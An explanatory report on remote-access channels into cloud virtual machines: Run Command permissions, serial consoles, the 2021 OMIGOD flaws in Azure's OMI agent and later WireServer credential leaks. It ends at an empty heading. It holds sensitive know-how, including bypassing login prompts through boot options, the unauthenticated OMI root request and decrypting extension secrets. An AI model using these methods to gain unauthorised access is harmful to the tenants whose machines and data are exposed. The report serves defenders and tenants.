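AWS calls Run Command a "superior alternative" to enabling SSH, partly for network security reasons. An SSH server has to accept incoming connections, so anyone who can reach the port can try to break in. Many companies reduce this risk with a bastion host, a heavily protected machine that administrators must go through to reach the others, but someone has to maintain it. AWS says in *Amazon Systems Manager Session Manager* that the service requires neither open ports nor a bastion.

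The rest of the case is about SSH keys, which are files that people can copy and share. Each machine keeps its own list of the keys it accepts, so when an employee leaves, someone has to find every machine that accepts her key. With Session Manager, the tenant withdraws one cloud permission. The central logs also show which identity opened each session, whereas several people may have used the same key. AWS also argued in 2015 that Run Command would reduce the number of people who need direct access to machines.

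Given these advantages, a company with hundreds of machines and many old keys would probably be safer with Session Manager. But the same central permissions can grant far more access than the tenant intended. Wittig (2019), in *AWS SSM is a trojan horse*, describes a security workshop where a team of engineers showed how they used Systems Manager. They had not realised that they had also let everyone with access to their AWS account run commands as root on every machine.

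"Everyone" is a slight overstatement, because a person still needs a permission that covers Systems Manager. Wittig argues that people often have this permission without knowing it. AWS's ready-made policies for administrators and "power users" include it, and a manager who assigns one may be thinking of access to databases and storage rather than root on every server.

Restricting SendCommand and StartSession, as AWS advises, may not be enough. Wittig lists nine permissions that can lead to a command running on a machine. The other seven belong to features that automate tasks, schedule maintenance or keep a machine in a set configuration. When he wrote, AWS's documentation did not make clear whether a tenant could limit all nine to particular machines, and AWS's support staff could not tell him. A person who can change tags can also get around limits based on them, by relabeling a production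 server as a test server and then sending it commands. Wittig preferred to put each system in a separate AWS account, so that a mistake in one account's permissions doesn't expose the machines in another.

He also criticised the policy that AWS's documentation suggested for the instance role. The policy let every machine read and write all the storage in the tenant's account, so an engineer with no storage permissions could fetch the files by sending a command to a machine. By August 2019, two months after his article, AWS had deprecated that policy and was recommending a different one. The problem remains wherever a machine's role has wider permissions than the people who can send it commands.

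To use a stolen SSH key, a thief must be able to reach the machine's SSH port, and the key works only on machines that accept it, often for an ordinary account. A stolen cloud identity with permission to use Run Command works from anywhere the thief can reach the management API, and it can cover machines created after the tenant granted the permission. The tenant can, however, revoke the identity's access in one place.

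Many tenants never deliberately choose between the two. A company that manages its Azure machines entirely over SSH still has Run Command, because the agent is already on the machines and the permission comes with a common role. Even if the company manages its SSH keys well, they don't affect who can use Run Command.

### Permissions and defaults by cloud

| Feature | Permission | Account used | Prerequisite | Default state |
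|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Run Command | ssm:SendCommand | root or SYSTEM | A running SSM Agent with credentials and a route to Systems Manager | Many images include the agent, which is inert until it has credentials |
| AWS Session Manager | ssm:StartSession | ssm-user, with administrator rights | As for Run Command, with agent version 2.3.12 or later | As for Run Command |
| Azure action Run Command | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/action | root or SYSTEM | An Azure agent that reports ready, and outbound access on port 443 to return results | Available wherever the agent works; Azure adds the extension on first use |
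| Azure managed Run Command | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommands/write | root or SYSTEM, or a named account | A working Azure agent, version 2.4.0.2 or later on Linux | Available wherever a recent enough agent works |
| Google Cloud startup script | Permission to edit the machine's or project's metadata | root on Linux | The guest environment, and a boot | Available in all of Google's public images |
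| Google Cloud OS policy | Permission to assign OS policies | root on Linux | The OS Config agent | Inactive until the tenant turns on VM Manager and assigns a policy |

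## Serial consoles, offered by all three clouds by 2021

Run Command can repair a machine whose SSH server has failed, but only if the guest agent is running and can collect its instructions. If the guest stops halfway through booting, the agent isn't running yet, and if the guest's network settings are broken, the agent may be unable to collect instructions. For these cases, all three clouds let tenants connect to the guest's serial port.

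A serial port carries plain text, one character at a time. On older servers, it was a socket on the back where an administrator could plug in a terminal to work on a machine without a screen. On a virtual machine, the hypervisor imitates the port in software, and the guest treats it as ordinary hardware. The boot loader, which starts the operating system, can use the port, and so can the kernel, the system's core, which prints messages there as it starts.

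The host passes the console's text to a gateway elsewhere in the cloud, and the administrator connects to the gateway from a browser or an SSH program. Because the text doesn't cross the guest's network connection, the console works even if the guest has no working network, SSH server or guest agent. The tenant's firewalls don't cover it. AWS's *Configure access to the EC2 Serial Console* explains that the connection runs outside the tenant's virtual network, so AWS doesn't apply the network's security rules to it.

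### From reading to typing

At first, tenants could only read the serial port's output. Google made this output available through its API in October 2012, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes archive*. Google began letting tenants type into the port in June 2016, as a beta feature, and made this generally available in December 2016.

Azure's console entered public preview on 26 March 2018. Microsoft wrote in *Virtual Machine Serial Console access* (2018) that customers had consistently requested the feature. It became generally available on 26 September, according to Microsoft's *Serial console for Azure VMs now generally available* (2018).

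AWS was the last of the three to offer a serial console, on 30 March 2021. Until then, its customers could see console output only as a log or a screenshot, according to AWS's *Introducing the interactive EC2 Serial Console* (2021). The console worked on virtual machines built on Nitro, AWS's own virtualisation system.

### Who can connect

Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting using the serial console*, Microsoft's *Azure Serial Console for Linux* and AWS's access guide describe different defaults and checks:

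| | Google Cloud | Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | Off | On | Off |
| Switch | A metadata entry on the machine or project | A setting for the whole subscription or one machine | An account setting in each region |
| Permission needed | The Service Account User role on the machine's service account | Virtual Machine Contributor, on both the machine and the storage account for its boot logs | Permission to send an SSH key to the console service |
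| Proof of identity | An SSH key registered in advance | An Azure sign-in | An SSH key sent just before connecting |

AWS left the console off by default because access to it is a privileged operation that tenants should control tightly, according to the AWS News Blog's *Troubleshoot Boot and Networking Issues with New EC2 Serial Console*. Turning it on enables it for every machine in the account in that region. Anyone with permission to use the console can then connect to all of those machines, unless the tenant limits that person's permission to particular machines by identifier or tag.

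To open a session on AWS, a user sends a public SSH key to the console service and has 60 seconds to connect with the matching private key. The browser version does both steps automatically. According to AWS's *Connect to the EC2 Serial Console*, each machine supports one session at a time, and a session typically lasts an hour.

On Google Cloud, access again depends on the metadata, and anyone who can edit it can turn on the console and register a key. Google's gateway checks the key outside the guest, so the check works even if the guest agent has failed. Tenable, a security company, recommends leaving the console off in *Ensure 'Enable Connecting to Serial Ports' Is Not Enabled for VM Instance*, because the gateway can't restrict connections by network address. A stranger would still need the right private key, the username, and the machine's name, project and zone. Google's audit log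 records the network address, username and length of each session, as well as failed attempts.

Azure's default is the most permissive, although the console also requires boot diagnostics, the feature that collects a machine's boot logs. Microsoft says console users need multi-factor authentication if their organisation requires it, because they connect through the Azure portal. Microsoft's *az serial-console* lists a command that connects without the portal, although Microsoft's guide describes the portal as the only way in. The criminal group UNC3944 has used Azure's console in intrusions. Tenants on all three clouds can disable consoles by policy.

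### The login prompt

Passing the cloud's checks gives a user access to the console but not root access to the guest. If the guest has booted normally, the console shows its login prompt, and the user needs a local username and password, which Run Command doesn't require.

On many machines, no password will work. Alliance Doc's *VM recovery via cloud console* notes that most cloud images lock the root account, so Linux rejects every password for it. AWS's own images have no user with a password, and Google's Linux images don't allow local users to log in with one, although its Windows images do. An Azure machine that the tenant set up with only SSH keys won't accept a password either.

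This protects the guest from intruders but can also lock out its owner. Roark's *How-To Setup Serial-Console to Access Your VM* tells customers of Crusoe, a cloud that rents out GPU machines, to set a local password while SSH still works, because they can't set one after it fails. Crusoe's images reject passwords over SSH by default, so outsiders can't use SSH to guess the new password.

On the three large clouds, someone with wider permissions can create a password from outside the guest:

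- On Azure, the role that opens the console also includes Run Command, and the portal can reset a password through an extension. Both need a working agent.
- On Google Cloud, anyone who can edit the metadata can add a startup script that creates an administrator account with a password. Google publishes this as a recovery procedure.
- On AWS, an administrator can attach the machine's system disk to a second machine and set a root password there, according to AWS's *How do I access the EC2 Serial Console*.

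A locked password is therefore a real barrier only to someone who has few cloud permissions beyond console access. The AWS and Google methods also require a restart, which someone may notice.

On Azure, a user who loses the serial console connection stays logged in to the guest, and the next person to connect gets the same session. If the first user was working as root, the second gets root without entering a password. Microsoft recommends setting a timeout on Linux, which the tenant has to do inside the guest.

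### Ways around the prompt

A console user can intervene before the login prompt, which appears only at the end of a normal boot. Most Linux systems start from GRUB, a boot loader whose menu lets a user choose a kernel and edit its startup options. AWS's *Troubleshoot your Amazon EC2 instance using the EC2 Serial Console* explains that users can reach this menu through the console but not over SSH. One of these options starts Linux in single-user mode, a minimal state for repairs.

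Whether single-user mode requires a password depends on the guest. AWS's instructions end at a login prompt, whereas Microsoft suggests using this mode to reset a forgotten administrator password. According to Alliance Doc, a locked root account can make single-user mode useless. But someone who can edit the boot options can get root access without logging in if they have the kernel run a different program in place of the one that normally starts everything else, including the login prompt.

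A failed boot can have the same result. On Crusoe, a guest that can't mount one of its disks may stop in emergency mode, where pressing Enter opens a root shell with no password. AWS's instructions for emergency mode include a login, so a tenant has to test its own images to learn whether they require one.

The boot menu may also be inaccessible from the serial console. According to AWS's *Prerequisites for the EC2 Serial Console*, tenants have to configure the menu for the serial port on Amazon Linux 2, Ubuntu and Red Hat machines, but CentOS images have it ready. Microsoft encourages tenants to set up the menu in advance because it speeds up recovery, though this would also let an intruder with console access work faster.

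Linux also has a set of emergency commands called SysRq, which the kernel accepts directly, whatever else the machine is doing. Without logging in, a console user can use them to print memory use, end every process, or crash or restart the machine. None of them opens a shell, but the user could still stop a long job. The restart command also returns the user to the boot menu, even if they lack cloud permission to restart the machine. On AWS, the tenant first has to enable the full set inside the guest.

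On Windows, the console can connect to the Special Administration Console (SAC), a text-based recovery tool. Microsoft has enabled SAC in Azure's standard Windows images since March 2018. A user can open a command shell from SAC, but the shell requires a Windows login. On AWS, the tenant has to turn SAC on, which interferes with the Windows launch agents because they use the same serial port. For example, the AWS console can no longer retrieve the machine's password.

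A tenant can configure the guest to automatically log in a chosen user on the serial port, which is convenient on a test machine. If that user is root, permission to open the console is as powerful as permission to run commands.

### What the output can reveal

Someone who can only read the console can still learn about the machine, because boot messages commonly include its name, its operating system version and the disks it failed to mount. On AWS, reading the log doesn't require a user with a password. On Google Cloud, people with the right permission can still fetch the output when the interactive console is turned off, and Google keeps the latest 1 MiB from each of a machine's four ports.

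Startup scripts are a bigger risk because Google has sent their output to the serial port since May 2013. A script that prints a storage key while downloading a model's weights would show the key to anyone who can read the port.

Azure's boot diagnostics feature saves all text visible on the console to its logs, including any secrets that a command displays. Microsoft says that the console service itself doesn't store any text and that the logs don't contain console passwords. It recommends SSH for work that involves secrets. Anyone with permission to read the diagnostics storage can see the logs. The feature also takes a screenshot of the machine, according to Microsoft's *Boot diagnostics*.

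The serial port is too slow to carry a large model's weights. Google normally fixes its speed at 115,200 bits per second, or about 11.5 kilobytes per second, so copying one terabyte would take more than two and a half years. A thief would more likely use the console to get root access and then send the files over the guest's network.

### Bare-metal machines

A bare-metal machine is a whole physical server that runs the tenant's operating system directly, without the cloud's hypervisor. AWS extended its serial console to these machines on 11 April 2023, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Serial Console is now available on EC2 bare metal instances* (2023). The exceptions include Macs, several high-memory servers and g5g.metal, the only excluded bare-metal type with a GPU or other accelerator.

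A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share a hypervisor but may still have the operator's console. Google's console works on bare-metal machines in its main computing service, but the tenant should set the guest's port to 115,200 bits per second, because a slower setting can garble the text. Google has a separate console for Bare Metal Solution, another service that supplies physical servers. According to Google Cloud's *Configure the interactive serial console*, that console requires recent server firmware, and Google may disconnect sessions after 30 days.

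### Boot-loader passwords and disk encryption

A tenant can set a GRUB password that users must enter before editing the boot options. This blocks the most direct way around a locked root account, but it doesn't affect SysRq or prevent a failed boot from ending in a root shell. It also doesn't stop someone with permission to attach the disk to another machine, as in AWS's recovery procedure, because that machine uses its own boot loader.

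Disk encryption can close this gap, depending on who controls the key. Clouds encrypt stored disks, which protects the data if someone steals the hardware, but they decrypt the disk whenever an authorised user starts the machine, even if someone has edited the boot options. If the guest itself encrypts the disk and an administrator types the passphrase at each boot, someone who doesn't know the passphrase can't read the files through the boot menu or from a second machine. The administrator can type it through the serial console, but someone has to be available to do so at every restart.

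Many tenants prefer to have the machine fetch its key automatically, but this could also unlock the disk for an intruder who has changed the boot options. To prevent this, the service that holds the key can require an attestation, a signed hardware report of the software the machine started with, and withhold the key if the report is wrong.

None of this protects a machine that is already running, because a run command or an open root session on the console can still reach the weights.

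## OMIGOD, the 2021 flaws in Azure's OMI agent

Run Command and the serial consoles check a person's cloud permissions before giving access to a guest. In 2021, researchers at the security company Wiz found that four flaws in Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), another piece of Azure software, could give an attacker root on a tenant's Linux machine without any cloud permission. Wiz named the flaws OMIGOD and published the technical details in *OMIGOD*. The worst flaw worked over a network and didn't require a password.

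### What OMI does and how it reached tenants' machines

OMI is a management program for Linux and Unix that administrators use to collect performance figures and keep settings consistent across many machines. Windows already had a similar tool, WMI. According to Microsoft's *Open Management Infrastructure* (2012), the company wanted an equivalent that followed published standards and was small enough for mobile and embedded devices. It worked with The Open Group, an industry standards body, to release the source code. Security was then considered one of OMI's strengths, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure OMI Vulnerabilities, Dubbed 'OMIGOD,' Still Not Patched* (2021).

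OMI does most of its work through modules called providers. One reports on the Apache web server, for example, and another on MySQL databases. The provider for System Center Operations Manager, a Microsoft product that companies use to monitor their servers, can run any shell command. A user sends the command with a username and password, and OMI runs it with that user's privileges, so nobody should be able to do more through OMI than they could by logging in.

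Azure's extensions for collecting logs, gathering diagnostics, managing updates and enforcing settings all installed OMI on Linux guests during setup. A tenant who enabled log collection also got OMI, running as root, without being told, according to Wiz's *“Secret” Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021). A flaw in OMI therefore affected all of these services.

Tenants had little chance of noticing OMI, because Azure's portal didn't mention it, even in its lists of extensions, and Microsoft had published almost nothing about its role in Azure. Wiz itself missed one of the affected services, Azure Container Insights, until two readers pointed it out. Microsoft (2021) also found vulnerable versions of OMI in some Marketplace images, so a new machine could contain it before the tenant had enabled any service.

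### An identity record filled with zeros

OMI divides its work between two processes. The front end takes requests from users and runs under a low-privilege account called omi. The back end runs as root and has the requests carried out. Only the omi account can connect to the back end, so users have to go through the front end. This division normally improves security, because the process that handles untrusted input has few privileges.

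The back end can't determine who sent a request, so it relies on the front end to attach a record containing the Linux ID numbers of the user and the user's group. Root's user ID is 0. When someone opened a connection, OMI filled the record with zeros and replaced them with the real numbers only after the user had logged in. Until then, the record identified the user as root.

This did no harm as long as OMI rejected every request from a user who hadn't logged in, but in at least two places it failed to do so.

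### The remote flaw

CVE-2021-38647 was a mistake in the password check for requests from the network. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) These requests use HTTP, the protocol of the web, and carry the username and password in a field called the authorisation header. OMI's code led to three outcomes:

- If the header contained the right password, OMI ran the command with that user's privileges.
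- If the header contained a wrong password, OMI refused the request.
- If the request had no header, the code checked only whether an earlier login on the same connection had failed. On a new connection none had, so OMI treated the request as authorised.

A request without an Authorization header therefore reached the back end with its record still full of zeros, and the command ran as root. This gave someone with no password more privileges than an ordinary user who supplied the right one. The attack took a single request, and Wiz compared the flaw to those of the 1990s.

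According to Wiz, the smallest possible fix was to start the record with an invalid value instead of zeros, so that a request that got past the password check would not have belonged to root. *Understanding the impact of OMIGOD (CVE-2021-38647)* (2021), by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found that Microsoft's corrected version no longer answers requests that have no authorisation header.

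### The three local flaws

The other three flaws were useful only to someone who could already run code on the machine. CVE-2021-38648 gave that person another way to get root. Programs on the machine sent requests to the front end through a socket, a special file for passing messages, which any local user could open. OMI's own command-line tool sent two messages, one to log the user in and one with the command. The front end had special rules for login messages and a few other kinds, but it passed everything else to the back end without checking whether the sender had logged in.

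A program that skipped the login message could therefore have its command run as root, because nothing had replaced the zeros. The remote flaw had a similar result, but fixing the header check would not have prevented this one, since local messages took a different path through the code.

CVE-2021-38645 let a local program forge an answer from the back end. The front end used the same code to handle messages from users and from the back end, and didn't check which side had sent them. An attacker could start a login with a false password and then, before the real refusal arrived, send a message reporting that the login had succeeded and the user was root. Wiz needed repeated attempts because the attack depended on timing and an unrelated bug kept crashing the front end.

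CVE-2021-38649 also allowed a local user to gain root, but Wiz published no explanation of its cause.

### Which machines an outsider could attack

To use the remote flaw, an attacker had to reach OMI over the network, usually on port 5985, 5986 or 1270. OMI opened a port by default when an administrator installed it by itself. Operations Manager and Azure's State Configuration service, which keeps machines in a set configuration, also opened one because they manage Linux machines remotely. Most Azure services installed OMI without opening a port. Microsoft classified the products this way:

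| Product | Where it ran | What the flaws allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OMI installed by itself | Any cloud or a company's own servers | Remote takeover |
| System Center Operations Manager | A company's own servers | Remote takeover |
| Azure Automation State Configuration and its extension | Azure or a company's own servers | Remote takeover |
| Log Analytics agent, Update Management | Azure or a company's own servers | Local escalation to root |
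| Azure Automation, Diagnostics, Security Center, Sentinel, HDInsight, Container Monitoring Solution | Azure | Local escalation to root |
| Azure Stack Hub | A company's own servers | Local escalation to root |

Intruders often need local privilege escalation. Someone who had taken over a web application could use a vulnerable OMI to become root and install software that would survive a restart.

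An ordinary firewall could stop the remote attack. A tenant's network security groups cover incoming connections to OMI's ports, though not the Azure VM Agent's traffic to WireServer, and Microsoft recommended using them to restrict access. A rule that blocked only traffic from the internet would still have left the ports open to the tenant's other machines. An intruder on one of those machines could have used the remote flaw to take over the rest.

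### Counting the exposed machines

Published figures for the number of exposed customers and machines vary widely. Wiz reported that over 65% of the Azure customers it sampled were exposed. It elsewhere called the sample small, and it didn't say how many customers it sampled or how it chose them. Wiz also estimated that the flaws affected thousands of customers and millions of machines, which it called a conservative estimate. Wiz has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells a cloud security product that finds machines with vulnerable versions of OMI.

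The 65% covers all four flaws together. A customer who had only enabled log collection would count as exposed, although nobody could have attacked that customer's machines remotely through OMI. Microsoft described a much smaller group, saying the remote flaw affected only customers whose management product enabled remote access to OMI, and it named Operations Manager and State Configuration.

Internet scans support Microsoft on this point. Tenable's *CVE-2021-38647 (OMIGOD)* (2021) noted early reports of over two million possibly exposed machines. Censys found 2.3 million machines with one of the three ports open, but Windows uses two of those ports for remote management, and many unrelated services use them too. An OMI server also closes the connection without replying to the requests scanners normally send, so an ordinary scan can't identify it.

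Censys therefore built a test machine with OMI, worked out which requests it would answer, and scanned again. It had expected thousands of exposed machines and found 56, most of them in Azure. They included machines at a major health organisation and two large entertainment companies. A better scan on 17 September raised the total to 101. Censys concluded that a tenant probably had to make a deliberate effort to expose OMI to the internet.

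Another search at the time found 15,600 Linux servers on Azure that were connected to the internet, whether or not they were vulnerable, according to The Record's *DDoS botnets, cryptominers target Azure systems after OMIGOD exploit goes public* (2021). Volunteers at DIVD, a Dutch group that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, ran their own scan and found few OMI servers on the internet and none that seemed vulnerable (Oosting, 2021, *DIVD-2021-00026*). The group closed the case for lack of targets but still considered the flaws a significant risk to any network that an intruder had already entered.

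Wiz's 65% and Censys's 101 can both be right, because Wiz counted customers who had a vulnerable OMI somewhere, while Censys counted machines reachable from the internet. The number of machines that an intruder could have reached from inside a tenant's network is somewhere between, and nobody has measured it. Alon Schindel, who led threat research at Wiz, told The Record that the company couldn't scan for attacks from inside a network.

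### From the first report to the botnets

Wiz reported all four flaws to Microsoft on 1 June 2021, and Microsoft confirmed them between 12 and 23 July. On 12 August, Microsoft fixed them in OMI's public source code, in a change labelled "Enhanced Security". It released the corrected version, 1.6.8-1, on 8 September.

For those 27 days, tenants had no official release to install, while anyone who followed the project could compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack machines still running the old version. Wiz questioned whether this was responsible, though it didn't report any attacks from that period. Open-source projects have to publish their fixes, but Microsoft could have published this one on the day of the release.

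Microsoft and Wiz disclosed the flaws on 14 September. Two days later a security firm put a working attack on GitHub, and others began using it within hours. On 16 September GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, first saw about ten addresses trying to exploit the flaw. It saw about 80 later that day, according to Tenable, and more than 100 by the next morning, according to The Record.

Ullrich (2021), in *#OMIGOD Exploits Captured in the Wild*, attributed about half of the scans for OMI's ports to researchers, who seemed to check only whether a port was open. The rest included attempts to take over machines.

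The attackers that researchers observed mostly wanted computing power, so they used the machines to mine cryptocurrency or added them to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that can flood a website with traffic. Cado Security described the operators of Mirai, a well-known family of botnet software, as racing other botnets to reach vulnerable machines first. SecurityWeek (2021) reported that Mirai also appeared to close OMI's encrypted port after taking over a machine, which would keep rivals out.

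More serious intruders used the flaws too. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the remote flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 3 November 2021, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2021-38647* records its use in ransomware campaigns. The catalogue also lists a local flaw in OMI (cyber.trackr.live's *Microsoft Open Management Infrastructure (OMI) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* reproduces the entry), which suggests that some intruders broke in by other means and then used OMI to become root.

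To find out whether this had happened, a tenant needed records from inside the guest. Microsoft advised looking for commands run from the Operations Manager provider's working directory, but that helped only if the machine had already been recording every program it started. Tenants could also turn on detailed logging for the provider, though this would show only later attempts.

### Who had to install the fix

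Microsoft first told tenants to install the new version from its package repository, but this didn't work because Azure's Linux machines weren't configured to use that repository, according to Wiz. Microsoft corrected the guidance the same afternoon, after Wiz contacted it. To check whether they needed the fix, tenants had to log in to each Linux machine and look for OMI among the installed packages. Microsoft later supplied a script that could search all the machines in a subscription and update them.

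On 15 September, Azure services were still installing the vulnerable version of OMI on new machines. Microsoft took three days to replace it, according to The Record, so companies that had hurried to rebuild their servers got the flaws back. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, called this "jaw dropping".

On 16 September, Microsoft published guidance telling customers they "must update" the vulnerable extensions as fixes became available. The Register's *WTF?* (2021) counted six affected services that would update automatically over several days and seven that customers had to update by hand. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Azure OMI Agents* (2021), from the team that protects the European Union's institutions, said the services that had installed OMI should handle the upgrade, but told readers to check. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Security Update for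 Azure Linux Open Management Infrastructure* (2021) told organisations to make sure both the automatic and the manual updates were applied, and to restrict outside access to the three ports.

The argument was over how cloud providers and tenants divide security work. Under the shared responsibility model, the provider protects its infrastructure and the tenant protects everything inside its own virtual machines. According to Data Center Knowledge, Microsoft didn't consider itself responsible for OMI because the agent ran inside tenants' machines. Wiz replied that tenants can't patch a program they have never heard of. The Register added that cloud companies usually fix such flaws quietly before anyone publishes them.

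Microsoft was in a far better position than its customers to find and repair OMI. It had used its administrator rights to install the program on their machines without telling them, and it had a working channel for replacing extensions. It did have some reason to be careful, since an operator that changes software inside customers' machines can break them, and Wiz itself asked whether a cloud provider should have administrator rights there at all.

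By 18 September, Microsoft had promised to update OMI automatically where Azure services had installed it, with a target date of 22 September, according to Wiz. It reported on 30 September that the updates were complete. Its last change to the guidance, on 5 October, corrected a version number for Azure Stack Hub.

Some customers still had to update OMI by hand, including anyone who had installed it by itself and companies that ran the affected products on their own servers. On HDInsight, Azure's service for analysing large amounts of data, tenants whose settings had blocked the update had to run a script on every machine in each cluster. Companies with Operations Manager 2019 could install the corrected OMI themselves in September, but Microsoft didn't release an agent for that product with the fix built in until October.

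Because the repair was staggered, accounts of OMIGOD give different dates for the patch. SecurityWeek puts it in August, when Microsoft changed the source code. Wiz's timeline gives 8 September, the day of the official release, while Oosting gives 16 September, when Microsoft published its guidance on the Azure extensions. Tenants relying on those extensions may not have had the fix until the end of September.

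### Later flaws in OMI

*Microsoft Open Management Infrastructure* on stack.watch lists five more OMI flaws that Microsoft disclosed by March 2024: two in 2022, one in 2023 and two in 2024.

The June 2022 flaw, CVE-2022-29149, also concerned messages between OMI's components. The components used a secret value to verify each other's messages, but OMI generated it with a predictable random number generator, according to Wiz's *CVE-2022-29149*. A local user could exploit this to gain higher privileges. The flaw scored 7.8 out of 10 for severity. GCVE (2022), a public record of flaws, lists the Log Analytics agent, Update Management and State Configuration among the affected products.

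Tenants again had to install the fix by hand, but the process improved. Wiz confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaw and found gaps in what Microsoft had told customers about it, according to Wiz's *Securing Azure middleware agents with new auto-patching capabilities* (2022). The two companies then arranged a joint release of updates. Azure's automatic extension updates began to cover three agents that depended on OMI, for log collection, configuration and diagnostics. By then Microsoft had also documented OMI, though Wiz's *Revisiting OMI* warned that customers might still not know they had it. Wiz also compiled a wider list of agents that cloud providers install in tenants' machines.

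In August 2022, Microsoft disclosed another privilege escalation flaw, in OMI as used by Operations Manager, and in November 2023 it disclosed a flaw that could leak information. The two flaws from March 2024 were more worrying because one of them, CVE-2024-21334, allowed remote code execution. *CVE-2024-21334* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.8, the same as the 2021 remote code execution flaw.

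The cause this time was a use-after-free error, in which a program releases a piece of memory but continues to use it. An attacker may be able to control what the memory contains by then. Such errors are common in programs written in C, such as OMI, and have nothing to do with passwords or identity records. OMI version 1.8.1-0 fixed the flaw, and Microsoft released an Operations Manager agent with the same version number that month.

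### The end of the Log Analytics agent

The Log Analytics agent had brought OMI to many of Azure's Linux machines. Microsoft retired it on 31 August 2024 in favour of the newer Azure Monitor Agent. Swatidevgan (2025) announced in *Log Analytics Agent-based Azure Management Services* that two services built on the old agent, Update Management and a service that tracked changes to machines, would begin to shut down on 28 February 2025.

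The old agent could still send data for another year. Microsoft scheduled the final shutdown of the receiving systems for 2 March 2026, after a twelve-hour test pause, according to Windows Report's *Azure Monitor Alert*. Microsoft warns that uploads can stop at any time after that date without further notice.

None of this removes software from a tenant's machines. Microsoft lists removal of the old agent as a separate step, after the tenant has set up and tested the new one. A tenant who skipped that step may still have an unsupported agent, and OMI with it, on a machine that no longer sends data to Azure. Tenants can still install the old agent as an extension, though not from the portal, so an outdated automated setup script could keep adding it to new machines.

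### Where OMI remains in 2026

By June 2026, Microsoft's GitHub page for the project, *Open Management Infrastructure*, carried a notice that the company planned no more security patches for OMI and would soon archive the code. The page still listed Operations Manager and ten other products as using OMI, including some that Microsoft had already retired.

Operations Manager is the clearest case of OMI still being used. Its agent for Linux and Unix installs OMI along with its own files, according to Microsoft's *Administer and configure the UNIX* guide. Microsoft shipped a new version of that agent in November 2025 for the 2025 edition. Unless Microsoft maintains a private copy of OMI for Operations Manager customers, it is unclear how they will get a fix if someone finds another flaw. These customers also run OMI in the configuration that allows remote takeover when the password check fails.

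Anyone can also install OMI by itself. In March 2026, Microsoft still offered it in the package repository for Ubuntu 24.04, in a folder last changed in September 2024. By default, OMI listens for encrypted connections on port 5986.

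## Later flaws in agents and their channels, and the redesigns that followed

After OMIGOD, Wiz started a public list on GitHub in 2022 to find out what else cloud providers had installed in their customers' machines. The list, which Dark Reading's *Beware the 'Secret Agent' Cloud Middleware* calls the Cloud Middleware Dataset, records each agent and how it could help an attacker. Wiz asked other researchers to help keep the list current, and expected that some agents were still unknown to both researchers and customers. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the list in 2026, so it is best used as a starting point for tenants inspecting their own machines.

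Researchers have since found flaws in agents from all three clouds, and most of them repeat a few mistakes.

### Secrets in Azure's channel

WireServer supplies the key that decrypts an extension's protected settings. The agent requests the key by sending a certificate, and WireServer encrypts the key so that only the certificate's owner can use it. Litvak (2021) found in *CVE-2021-27075* that WireServer accepted any certificate. A process could therefore create its own certificate, request the key and decrypt the protected settings of every extension on the machine.

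The remaining obstacle was the guest's firewall rule, which let only root reach WireServer. Litvak found two ways around it. The metadata service's address, which the rule didn't cover, led to the same server. The rule also didn't apply to Docker containers, which run programs separately from the rest of the system.

An unprivileged local process could therefore read secrets meant for root. The VMAccess extension, which resets passwords, made this more dangerous because it left the new password in its settings after the reset. A process that read it could become an administrator and get into other machines where the tenant had reused the password. Microsoft fixed the flaw by reworking the Linux extension system, and tenants didn't have to do anything.

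The fix didn't stop processes that already had root. In May 2023, the security company CyberCX showed that such a process could still get the key with a certificate it had made itself. CyberCX was mainly concerned about server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a web application into fetching an address the outsider chooses. The tenant's network firewall doesn't stop the request because it comes from inside the guest. The guest's own rule blocks it unless the application runs as root or, on Windows, as an administrator. CyberCX often found applications running with those privileges.

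The more of the request an outsider controlled, the more they could get. HostGAPlugin, the relay for extension packages, returned the encrypted settings in response to even the simplest kind of request. WireServer released the key to decrypt them only if the request had an extra header, which many forged requests can't include. HostGAPlugin's response also contained a link to the storage where the agent leaves its status messages. Even without the key, anyone with the link could read the output of Run Command scripts there in plain text or interfere with the messages. In CyberCX's demonstration, an administrator had used Run Command to create an account, and the decrypted script contained the password.

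Researchers at Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, later found a case in Azure's Kubernetes service where the attacker didn't need root (McClendon, McNamara and Paullus, 2024, *"WireServing" Up Credentials*). Kubernetes is software that runs containers in units called pods, which it spreads across a cluster of machines called nodes. In clusters with a certain combination of Azure network settings, a program in a pod could reach both WireServer and HostGAPlugin, even if it ran under an ordinary account.

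The settings that a pod could decrypt included the script that set up its node. That script contained a token that new nodes use to prove they belong to the cluster. With the token, an attacker could request a certificate in the name of an existing node, and Azure signed such requests automatically. The certificate let the attacker read the secrets of every program running on that node. An attacker who started in one container could repeat this for each node and collect the secrets of all the programs in the cluster.

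Microsoft fixed the underlying problem after Mandiant reported it. McClendon and colleagues also recommend network policies that let pods reach only the services they need, which would block this kind of attack even on a service the tenant does not know about.

Google's Kubernetes service had a similar weakness in 2018. Google first hid the token behind a proxy, then in September 2019 introduced a design that doesn't depend on a token. A node now proves its identity with an attestation from its virtual security chip. Only root on the node can use the chip, and the attestation is valid only for that node. New clusters have had this by default since January 2021. The comparison comes from Google's employees, but Google did remove the reusable secret, while Azure still relied on keeping it out of reach.

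Root can still read protected settings on Azure. NetSPI's *Decrypting VM Extension Settings with Azure WireServer* provides scripts that do this on Windows and Linux, with sample output from September and October 2025. The scripts get the settings from WireServer, so a tool that watches the agent's local files won't detect this. Microsoft can't simply remove this access because the agent needs it to work. Any secret in an extension's settings is therefore available to an intruder who later gains root. NetSPI advises tenants to give extensions temporary credentials or references to secrets stored elsewhere.

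### Names that a root process doesn't check

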